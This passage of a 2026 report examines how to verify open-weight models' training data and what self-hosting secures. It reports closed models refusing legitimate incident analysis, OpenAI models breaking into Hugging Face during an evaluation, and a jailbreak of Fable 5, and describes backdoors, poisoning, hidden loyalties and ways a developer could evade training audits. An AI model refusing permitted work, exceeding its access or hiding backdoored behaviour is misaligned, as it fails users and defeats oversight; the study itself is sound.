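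Openness explains part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that fully open developers probably can't use some data, and that this affects performance. Size must matter too, since the larger Apertus has only about a tenth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has trained two models at the scale of Kimi K3 that differ only in their data, one using publishable data and the other using everything a company could collect.

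### Tracing an answer back to the training data

When training data is published, users can look up where a model's words may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Ai2's models. It finds the longest runs of tokens in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the matching documents by relevance.

The tool can search trillions of tokens because it uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining list, so finding a phrase in 4 trillion tokens takes about

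log₂(4,000,000,000,000) ≈ 42

comparisons.

A match shows that the published data contains the phrase, but not that the model got it from that document, since thousands of others may contain it too. If the model learned a fact from one page and put it in its own words, the tool finds nothing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each changed name had broken the match into short pieces that many documents share.

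An auditor can also use such an index to test the records. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that is nowhere in the published data, the developer has probably left something out. This test takes little work, but it only works for text that the model has memorised. The makers of Apertus trained it in a way that discourages memorisation, which is good for authors but makes the test less likely to reveal omissions.

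### Checking the records against the weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a more thorough check, for a verifier who can see all of the records. It divides training into segments, each of which ends with a saved checkpoint:

1. The developer computes a hash of every document, then hashes all of these together with a random number. The result is a seed, from which a public formula generates the starting weights and the order of the documents.
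2. The developer trains the model in that order, saves the checkpoints, and sets aside the last documents so that the model never trains on them.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that it produces the starting weights and the order in the records.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment, using about 1% of its documents, and lists the segments that look suspicious.
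6. The verifier retrains those segments and a few random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The seed is meant to prevent the developer from inventing a false training history that leads to the real weights. Without it, a developer could claim that training started from "random" weights that were already close to the final ones, or design documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. With the seed, changing one letter in one document changes the starting weights and the order of all the documents. A developer has to plan for this before training begins.

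The main cheap test in step 5 relies on memorisation. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

M(d, W) = average loss on the set-aside documents − loss on d

A model memorises a document most strongly just after training on it, then partly forgets it. The verifier therefore measures how much M rises over segment i:

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

If the records are true, Δ should on average be highest in the segment that used the document. This is a membership test, but conditions are much better than for tests on a finished model, because the model has only recently trained on the document and the previous checkpoint makes an excellent reference model.

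The same numbers limit how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. By definition, 10% of the set-aside documents fall in the lowest tenth of their own Δ values. Suppose that only 2% of a segment's documents score that low. Skipped documents would behave like set-aside ones, so if κ is the share that the developer skipped,

κ × 10% ≤ 2%

and κ is at most about 20%. The true share may well be zero, so a high limit is only a reason to retrain the segment.

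Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The tests exposed a false record made by joining two training runs, and another whose checkpoints were averages of earlier and later weights. They could also distinguish accurately reported segments from ones in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data. The tests use four sets of loss measurements, each covering 1% of the data, and each measurement takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the tests add up to about 1.3% of the training compute (4 × 1% × ⅓).

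Memorisation tests cannot find undeclared data, because the verifier would have to know the text to test for it. Extra data can still make the weights move unusually far during a segment, so the verifier knows which segment to check. Retraining that segment on only the declared data then gives different weights. In the experiment, this revealed a segment to which the researchers had added 5% of computer code.

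### How often random checks catch a false segment

If a developer falsifies a segment in a way that the tests that need little compute miss, the verifier will catch it only by happening to retrain that segment. If one of m segments is false and the verifier retrains s of them at random, the chance of catching it is s/m. With 100 segments, retraining 5 gives a 5% chance, and a 95% chance would require retraining 95.

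Random checks work better against widespread falsification. If 10 of the 100 segments are false, 5 checks catch at least one of them 42% of the time. If half are false, the chance is about 97%. Random checks would therefore probably catch a developer who secretly trained on pirated books throughout the run, but probably not one who added a small batch of documents in one place.

Retraining 5% of the segments in a $2.75 million run would cost about $137,500, and retraining 95% would cost about $2.6 million. Some models are cheap enough to retrain in full, so the verifier doesn't need to sample segments. Anyone with access to one suitable machine could repeat the whole pretraining of the smallest Olmicro model in about a day.

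### Why honest runs don't match exactly

Even an honest developer who repeats a segment of training will usually get slightly different weights, because computers round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format has no room for the extra 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A chip that trains a model splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it adds their results can vary between runs or between types of chip. The resulting differences grow over many training steps.

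The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match. If Ŵᵢ is the retrained checkpoint and Wᵢ is the developer's, the segment passes when

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / D < ε

where the bars denote distance, D is the average distance that the weights moved in the two versions of the segment, and ε is the tolerance. The verifier can set ε by retraining a segment several times and seeing how much the results vary.

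Anything that changes the weights by less than this tolerance can pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect small additions of data or small edits to the weights, so it can't rule out a backdoor. They also suggest that a developer might secretly lower the learning rate (the step size) temporarily to hide a suspiciously large change.

The protocol could also cover the pretraining of a model like Olmo 3, but not the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. The developer must hash the data before training starts, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of that data as it learns. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training, and access to data and weights that most companies keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer and verifier could run the checks on an isolated cluster that both trust.

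### Making training exactly repeatable

If repeated runs matched exactly, the verifier could compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance, and one added document would change the hash of its segment. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that runs can match exactly even on different types of Nvidia chip. The developer calculates more precisely than necessary, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the verifier can do the same. Their models were no larger than the original GPT-2.

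*Verde* (2025), by Arun and colleagues at the company Gensyn and elsewhere, instead fixes the order of the additions so that different chips give identical results. A referee can then settle a dispute between two companies that run the same training program but end with different weights. The referee compares their checkpoints from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part where they first diverge, and so on. If the run is divided into 100 segments, about seven comparisons find the first segment where the results differ. The referee then narrows the disagreement down to a single calculation and repeats only that. This takes very little computing power, but somebody has to repeat the whole training run, and at least one of the companies has to be honest.

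The fully open releases of 2026 make such checks easier to try. With Olmicro, an outsider can start from any of the 1,707 checkpoints, train to the next one on the published data, and compare the two results. Outsiders can't do this with Qwen or Kimi. Banaei and colleagues had already re-run one stage of an earlier Ai2 model's training.

### Signed records and secure hardware

Other methods produce evidence during training, so nobody has to repeat it. Software companies already use signed build records. When a server turns source code into a finished program, it also lists the hashes of the inputs, the commands it ran and the hash of the result, and signs the list with a private key. The same could work for a training run, with the dataset among the inputs and the weights as the result. Sending each record to a public log as training proceeds would prevent the developer from rewriting it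 later. Unlike a signature on a weight file alone, such a record ties the file to a particular dataset. But a developer who controls the server and its key can sign a false record.

Secure hardware is meant to solve this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and uses the key to sign a report containing that hash, a process called attestation. If the program also hashes its training data and the resulting weights, the report can link all three. The verifier can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key without seeing the data.

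Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to forge these reports. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. It uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and the researchers used it to extract attestation keys from Intel's secure hardware. This is a serious problem for auditing because large AI developers often control the machines they train on.

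| Evidence | Whom the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|
| Published data and code | The developer |
| Signed build record | Whoever runs the server and holds its key |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical access to the machines |
| Sampled retraining by a verifier | The verifier, who sees the confidential records |
| Public records that anyone can replay | Nobody, for the parts that the outsider replays |

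An attestation can also be valid even if the training data contains poisoned documents, just as a signature can be valid on a backdoored weight file.

### The EU's summary of training content

European law requires much less than any of this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. This applies to Alibaba and Nvidia as well as Mistral. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture must still publish the summary, but the Act exempts them from some of the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

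People who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have to publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they generally count as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most of the many thousands of models derived from Qwen probably used far less.

Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe private ones in general terms. They also have to say whether they used data from their customers or text generated by other models. For data collected from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company collected text from a million domains, its summary could leave out 900,000 of them. Developers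 give the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the authorities are to check that developers have met the duty, but not to go through the training data work by work.

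The summary contains no hashes or checkpoints, so an auditor can't use it to verify data lineage. But it gives outsiders a public statement they may be able to disprove, for instance by getting the model to reproduce long passages from a collection of books that the summary left out.

### Harmful documents in data that anyone can read

Even if a developer publishes everything and an exact replay confirms it, an auditor who reads a random sample of the training data could miss the documents that plant a backdoor. The larger version of Apertus 1.5 has been trained on 17 trillion tokens in total, which is 17 billion documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. In one experiment, 250 documents planted a simple backdoor. That many would make up 1 in 68 million of the Apertus documents, and an auditor who read a million documents at random would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing even one.

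Software can read every document, but it makes mistakes. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents would flag 17 million, and people would have to find the 250 planted documents among them. Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter for dangerous material that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it threw out many harmless documents. A developer who just wants cleaner data may accept that, but an auditor still couldn't tell from the results which documents somebody planted. The Apertus data also covers more than 1,800 languages, and few reviewers can judge text in most of them.

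Published data is more useful once somebody has a suspicion. If a user notices that a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, an index like OLMoTrace's can find the documents that contain the phrase. The developer can then remove them and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was first trained on them. But this search only works if there is a phrase to look for, and poisoned text doesn't have to contain a telltale phrase. In the subliminal learning experiments, for example, training data consisting of a list of numbers passed on an obsession with cats.

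## What running a model on one's own machines secures

Few organisations can check how a developer trained an open-weight model, but any of them can decide where to run it. Firms and governments that choose open weights often give sovereignty as the reason. They want to decide how to use and change the AI they depend on, and to keep it running even if an outsider wants to stop it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance drawing on a June 2026 workshop, reports that few countries expect to build everything at home and that most want enough control to act in their own interests. It suggests calling this "AI agency".

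How much control a customer gets depends on who runs the model and who controls the machines. With an API (application programming interface), the customer's software sends each request to a model that a supplier runs. The customer can instead download open weights and run them on its own computers or on computers rented from a cloud company. Only using its own computers is full self-hosting, because a cloud company controls the machines it rents out.

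| | API to a closed model | Open weights on a rented cloud | Open weights on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where data goes | To the supplier | To the cloud company's machines | Nowhere, unless other software sends it out |
| Who can cut off service | The supplier or its government | The cloud company or its government | Nobody remotely |
| Who decides on version changes | The supplier | The user | The user |
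| Which law applies | The user's and the supplier's | The user's and the cloud company's | Mainly the user's |
| Who can modify the model | The supplier | The user | The user |
| Where the next model comes from | The supplier | An open-weight developer | An open-weight developer |
| Who obtains the chips | The supplier | The cloud company | The user |

### Where the data goes

With an API, every prompt reaches the supplier, who decides how long to keep it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping that model's customer data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change did real harm to its relations with customers. A hospital whose rules forbade this retention could not use the model.

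If the customer runs open weights in a rented cloud, the model's developer sees none of the customer's data, but the cloud company might. Encryption protects stored files and network traffic, but ordinary chips must decrypt text to process it. Secure hardware is meant to hide the decrypted text even from the machine's owner, though attacks like TEE.fail may defeat it.

Model weights are only numbers, so a Chinese model on a Danish ministry's own server can't send data to China or anywhere else by itself. The software around the weights is riskier. Older model files often use Python's pickle format, which can run a program as soon as somebody loads the file. Silicon Sands News (2026), an investor newsletter, reports that a researcher at the security company JFrog found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, including one that gave an attacker control of the computer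 that loaded it. The newer safetensors format stores only data, so loading a safetensors file can't run a program.

An agent can also leak data by putting confidential text into a web request. The owner can prevent this, whatever the model does, by blocking all outgoing connections from the machine. But many agents need internet access to be useful.

### Whether someone can cut off the service

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after releasing them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on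 a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Silicon Sands News reports that his department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

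The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model worldwide within hours. It was a fairly mild test because Anthropic's other models kept working and customers could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, though Greenberg Traurig advised them to check their contracts and data rules first. According to the Stanford memo, the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch".

Customers who used the closed model Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too. Customers running Qwen or Llama on rented machines in the same clouds would have kept their model, because the order did not cover it. They could still lose the machines if the cloud company closed their account, by choice or on a government's instructions. But if they keep a copy of the weights elsewhere, they can restart on another cloud that has enough suitable chips.

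No supplier or foreign government can remotely switch off a model on the user's own servers without hacking them. An organisation that prefers a closed model for daily work can get part of this protection by keeping an open-weight model in reserve, as the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests in *Thought for the week*. The organisation needs to have tried the reserve model, because prompts and tools written for one model can work badly with another. Silicon Sands News therefore recommends measuring how many days it takes to move a working system from one model to the other.

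### Who decides when the model changes

When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8. A software company that relied on Fable 5 got this change without asking for it and could not go back to the earlier version.

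The American government has treated a supplier's power over its model as a danger. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

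The law is unsettled. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whatever its legal merits, the argument is about what a supplier could do, and it applies at least as well to a foreign customer. A French ministry that uses Claude or DeepSeek's API depends on a company that can change the model and on a government that can give that company orders.

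Downloading the weights removes this power, whether the user runs them in the cloud or on their own machines. The file stays the same until the user replaces it, but the developer's influence on its contents remains. The user can still change the model's behaviour by accident, for example by compressing the weights or updating the software that runs them.

Because nobody else can change a self-hosted model, its operator is responsible for repairing it. DeepSeek's R1-0528, for example, complied with nearly all the malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test, and every unmodified copy still has that weakness. An API supplier can fix such a fault for all its customers at once, while a self-hoster has to notice the problem, find a better version or a filter, and install it.

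### Which law applies

An API customer is usually subject to two legal systems, its own and the supplier's. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A German firm that rents machines in Frankfurt from an American cloud company is therefore within reach of American law, even if the model is French. If the firm runs the model in its own building, it deals mainly with German and EU law.

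Foreign law can still affect a self-hosted model through its licence or through sanctions. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American officials accused the company of distilling leading American models to build it, and the US government threatened investigations and sanctions against Chinese AI companies. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese ministry responded that companies in both countries widely practise distillation. American sanctions on Moonshot could not delete anyone's copy of K3, but a European bank with American business might stop using it.

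### China's draft export controls

The American order interrupted a service. China's proposed rules would instead restrict the supply of models to run on servers abroad, without restricting services, so they are more of a problem for self-hosters than for API customers.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their list of banned or restricted exports. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that the draft would also exempt small models running on a user's own device. A Chinese company that ran a restricted model in its own overseas cloud could face lighter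 restrictions than one that installed it on a customer's servers.

A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV has published the thresholds for China's export controls on large models, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The controls would apply to a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which puts it over the size threshold.

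The limit on training compute is harder to reach. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. If N is 50 billion, D would have to be about 330 trillion, nearly 20 times what the larger Apertus 1.5 has been trained on. Chinese developers would probably reach the limits on size or ranking first. The ranking rule is also unpredictable, since a developer can't know in advance how its next model will compare with its rivals' models.

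Other rules in the draft depend on the training data. They would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict the export of models of any size trained on "important data". A foreign customer with only the weights would have no reliable way to tell whether a model was trained on either.

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases, so it does not affect existing copies of K3, but it could affect K3's successors. The CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. If the account is right, open releases will continue, but with the state's knowledge and permission. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, similarly reads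 the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop open releases but is not doing so now.

The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published final rules by the end of that month. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way.

A company that uses Claude every day and keeps a Chinese model in reserve is therefore exposed to both governments, because the US government could interrupt its access to Claude and the Chinese government could withhold the next version of the reserve model.

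### Who can modify the model

Some API suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, but they set the terms and usually keep the resulting weights. Anyone with open weights can change the model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1, as far as the licence and their computing power allow. They can do this on rented machines as well as their own. But a user who lacks the training data can't remove a suspect document from it and retrain the model.

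Many governments use open weights to make a national model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 50 language model projects in the index, 40 disclose how they build their models. Among those 40, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and 4 do both.

The 23 projects that use an existing base named 36 base models in total, since some use several. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, including bases for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT. Mistral's models account for 7, including bases for Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT. Google's Gemma accounts for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, for 3. American companies therefore supplied nearly two-thirds of the bases.

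Qwen's share was small but growing. Only one project in the index used it before 2025, and one more adopted it each quarter that year. The best known is K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen 2.5. The index counts projects as of January 2026.

### Where the next model comes from

Greece can keep running Krikri and training it on Greek text whatever Meta does. But it can't make Meta release another Llama, and a model that its owner never replaces falls further behind each year. Running Krikri on Greek servers instead of an American cloud doesn't change this.

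Two of these suppliers, Meta and Alibaba, have shown signs of becoming less open. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said its Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and Chavez reports that Alibaba was signalling a similar change for Qwen. But both companies still release weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is open-weight, and Meta released another open-weight model in August 2026, according to Silicon Sands News.

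Governments also affect the supply. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a plan under which China would let developers release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive in China. They argue that Beijing supports open weights partly to make up for a shortage of computing power, which gives it a reason to let releases continue. But the same shortage can delay the models. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* blames American export controls on chips. A country waiting for a better Chinese base model therefore depends on American export policy as well as Chinese release policy.

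This dependence is weaker than dependence on a single API supplier. A government that has collected good training examples in its own language can reuse them with a different base model. If Meta stopped releasing weights, Indonesia could move to Gemma, Mistral or Qwen with some retraining and testing. It would be in serious trouble only if all the good suppliers stopped at about the same time.

Training from scratch avoids the need for a foreign base model, which is why South Korea's national contest requires it, but it costs more and often produces a weaker model, as with Switzerland's Apertus. The Stanford memo says countries need to work out which tasks can use "good enough" AI and which need the most advanced. A two-year-old model may be adequate for sorting letters to a tax office, but it is much riskier for a cyberdefence agency facing attackers with current models.

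### The hardware for Kimi K3

A self-hoster has to hold the whole model in the memory of its accelerators, the chips that run it. If Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take 4 bits (half a byte) each, they need

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's widely used H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory. Since 1,400 / 80 = 17.5, the weights alone fill at least 18 of them. At 8 bits per weight the number would be 35, and at 16 bits it would be 70.

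The model also needs working space for the text of each conversation and the intermediate numbers it computes. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so a realistic minimum is three servers, with 24 accelerators between them. These have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 520 for working space. An organisation that can't tolerate interruptions would want a second set of servers in case one fails.

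Renting 24 accelerators at $2 each per hour costs $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year. An owner instead pays for the machines up front, and then for electricity and cooling. Someone also has to install security patches, test new versions and keep the system running. These costs are nearly the same however much the staff use the model.

An API customer pays only for use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a customer sends three input tokens for every output token, the average is

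(3 × $8 + $40) / 4 = $16 per million tokens

At that price, the $1,152 daily cost of renting the accelerators would buy 72 million tokens. An office that uses 10 million tokens a day would pay $160 for the API, about a seventh as much. Even if staff cost nothing and the 24 accelerators could handle the load, self-hosting K3 would save money only above 72 million tokens a day. Another company would probably run K3 for much less than $16 per million tokens, which would raise the break-even point. At $3, for instance, it would be 384 million tokens a day.

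Small models are far cheaper to host. The 54-gigabyte version of Qwen fits on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, which rents for $48 a day at the same rate. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records without sending them anywhere can afford that, but the smaller model has to do the job well enough.

Self-hosting also makes the user responsible for obtaining the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. China's draft would restrict exports of some AI chip design technology, which could make it harder for other countries to develop alternatives with Chinese help. Chips that are already installed keep working after a ban on new sales, so their owner could keep running its current model for years. But it would struggle to replace failed chips, serve many more people or move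 to a model that needs more memory.

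## Whether sovereignty requires a model that can be verified

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides where its data goes and when the model changes. It usually can't tell whether somebody trained unwanted behaviour into the weights. Some critics therefore doubt that self-hosting makes anyone sovereign. Put as strictly as possible, the argument is:

1. An organisation is sovereign over an AI system only if it controls what the system does.
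2. It controls what the system does only if it knows that nobody else has shaped the system's behaviour against its interests.
3. Having the weights does not give it that knowledge.
4. Therefore, running an open-weight model on its own machines does not by itself make it sovereign.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### What control requires

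Some definitions of sovereignty do not require control over a model's answers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, distinguishes control over the systems a country already has from the capacity to build or obtain new ones. It describes control as deciding who can access, run, inspect and regulate a model, and does not mention the model's answers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly argues that governments need weights that no vendor can withdraw and that they can fine-tune on classified data, using machines cut off from outside networks.

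A ministry could have all of this and still lack control. Suppose an outsider can make its model recommend a certain policy by putting a phrase in a letter the ministry scans. The outsider then controls part of what the system does, even though the ministry owns every machine. So the first premise seems right, at least where people act on the output.

A domestic supplier doesn't guarantee this kind of control either. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) uses United Nations voting data and reports that a domestic firm's model doesn't necessarily share its government's international positions. It concludes that "sovereignty cannot be inferred from ownership alone".

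The second premise is the weak one, because a company can have control without knowing that it does. If nobody has tampered with its copy of Qwen, nobody else is steering it, whether or not the company can prove this. The premise also sets a standard that no one meets, since no known method can establish that a large model has no backdoor. By that standard, even Alibaba's executives don't control Qwen, because an employee might have planted one. Ministers can't rule out a disloyal official either, but they still control their ministries, imperfectly, by dividing up the work, checking it and dismissing people.

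In another way, the premise is too narrow, because it covers only behaviour that somebody designed to work against the user. DeepSeek-R1 probably wrote less secure code for Tibetan clients by accident, but a client who didn't know about the problem had no more control over it than they would have had over sabotage.

A better premise is that an organisation controls a system to the extent that it can catch and correct harmful behaviour before serious damage results, whoever caused it. The risk that remains is roughly

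expected loss = p × a × (1 − d) × L

Here p is the probability that the model contains a harmful behaviour, a is the chance that something activates it in use, d is the chance that the owner catches the result in time, and L is the damage if nobody does. Verifying the model would show how large p is. An owner who can't do that can still lower a by keeping untrusted text away from the model, raise d by checking its output, or lower L by using it only where mistakes do little harm.

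The third premise holds for behaviour with a secret trigger. When Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty in a model, black-box audits found nothing until the auditors knew whom it served. Retraining the model doesn't rule out such behaviour, since, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out, correcting the behaviours someone has tested does not show that no backdoor remains. Zingg and colleagues conclude that even when a model is fully open, with its training data published, users still have to trust its developer and, to some extent, the developers of any other models that generated training text.

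With the second premise amended, the argument no longer shows that self-hosters lack sovereignty in general. They have it for uses where they can catch or contain the model's errors.

### The July 2026 letter and the case for open weights

American officials discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restrictions on open weights, dated 24 July. The letter, posted on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and run them wherever they like, without being tied to one provider. It also argues that openness makes AI safer, because many researchers can examine a model and find its weaknesses, as they do with open-source software.

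The claims about data and suppliers are largely correct. The comparison with software is weaker, because outsiders can neither read weights like code nor rebuild them exactly. Zingg and colleagues add that repairing a program usually means changing a few lines of code, while reliably removing a fault from a model may require retraining the whole model. The signatories admit that modified models are hard to trace, but they don't discuss backdoors or undisclosed training data.

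In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues that companies with closed models ask the public to take their safety claims on faith, and that "safety that can’t be independently verified isn’t safety, it is a bet." Open weights let outsiders check many claims, and CrowdStrike relied on them to test R1. But even with the weights, outsiders can't verify that a model has no backdoor, so by Kostanyan's standard, trusting that it has none is also a bet.

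Kostanyan's best example is about whether a model can be used. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack, because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. It did not need to know how Zhipu had trained the model, because its engineers could check the model's explanations against the records.

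Many signatories profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines, and Meta and Mistral release models. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an open-weight developer that also signed. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes a market of companies, large and small, selling "sovereign AI" to governments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He agreed that open weights give customers greater control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Such tests would give self-hosters better evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour, but not about backdoors.

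Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei rejected accusations that it was trying to shield this business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed the letter. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, yet both signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

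### The case against relying on open weights

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital comes closest to the numbered argument. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that open weights give a company control over deployment but don't guarantee that the model is trustworthy or that better ones will follow. Sequoia does not allege that any Chinese model has a backdoor. It thinks the risk may be acceptable for many consumer products but not for defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

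Sequoia's proposal doesn't address this problem. It wants American frontier companies to sell Western developers the right to train on their models' outputs. That might produce better American open-weight models, but buyers could not verify them any more easily than Qwen. The proposal would also help the kind of start-up that venture firms like Sequoia fund. Sequoia praises the progress of Reflection, which employs the World Economic Forum article's author and so could gain from both sides of the debate.

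Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) bases a more technical case on how much harder a model is to understand than a compiled program. A compromised model could also cause harm without breaking anything. It could write slightly insecure code or recommend the wrong product, and the customer might not notice for a long time. Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but it is concerned about every model whose origins are unclear, whichever country it comes from.

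Semgrep sells software that scans code for security flaws, so it benefits when customers worry about code that models write. It also understates how hard ordinary software is to check. Zingg and colleagues note that bugs in public code can go unnoticed for years. But Semgrep's main point is consistent with the evidence from audits.

### How a closed API compares

Defenders of open weights can correctly reply that a customer who buys access through an API can verify even less, as a comparison based mostly on work by Zingg and colleagues shows.

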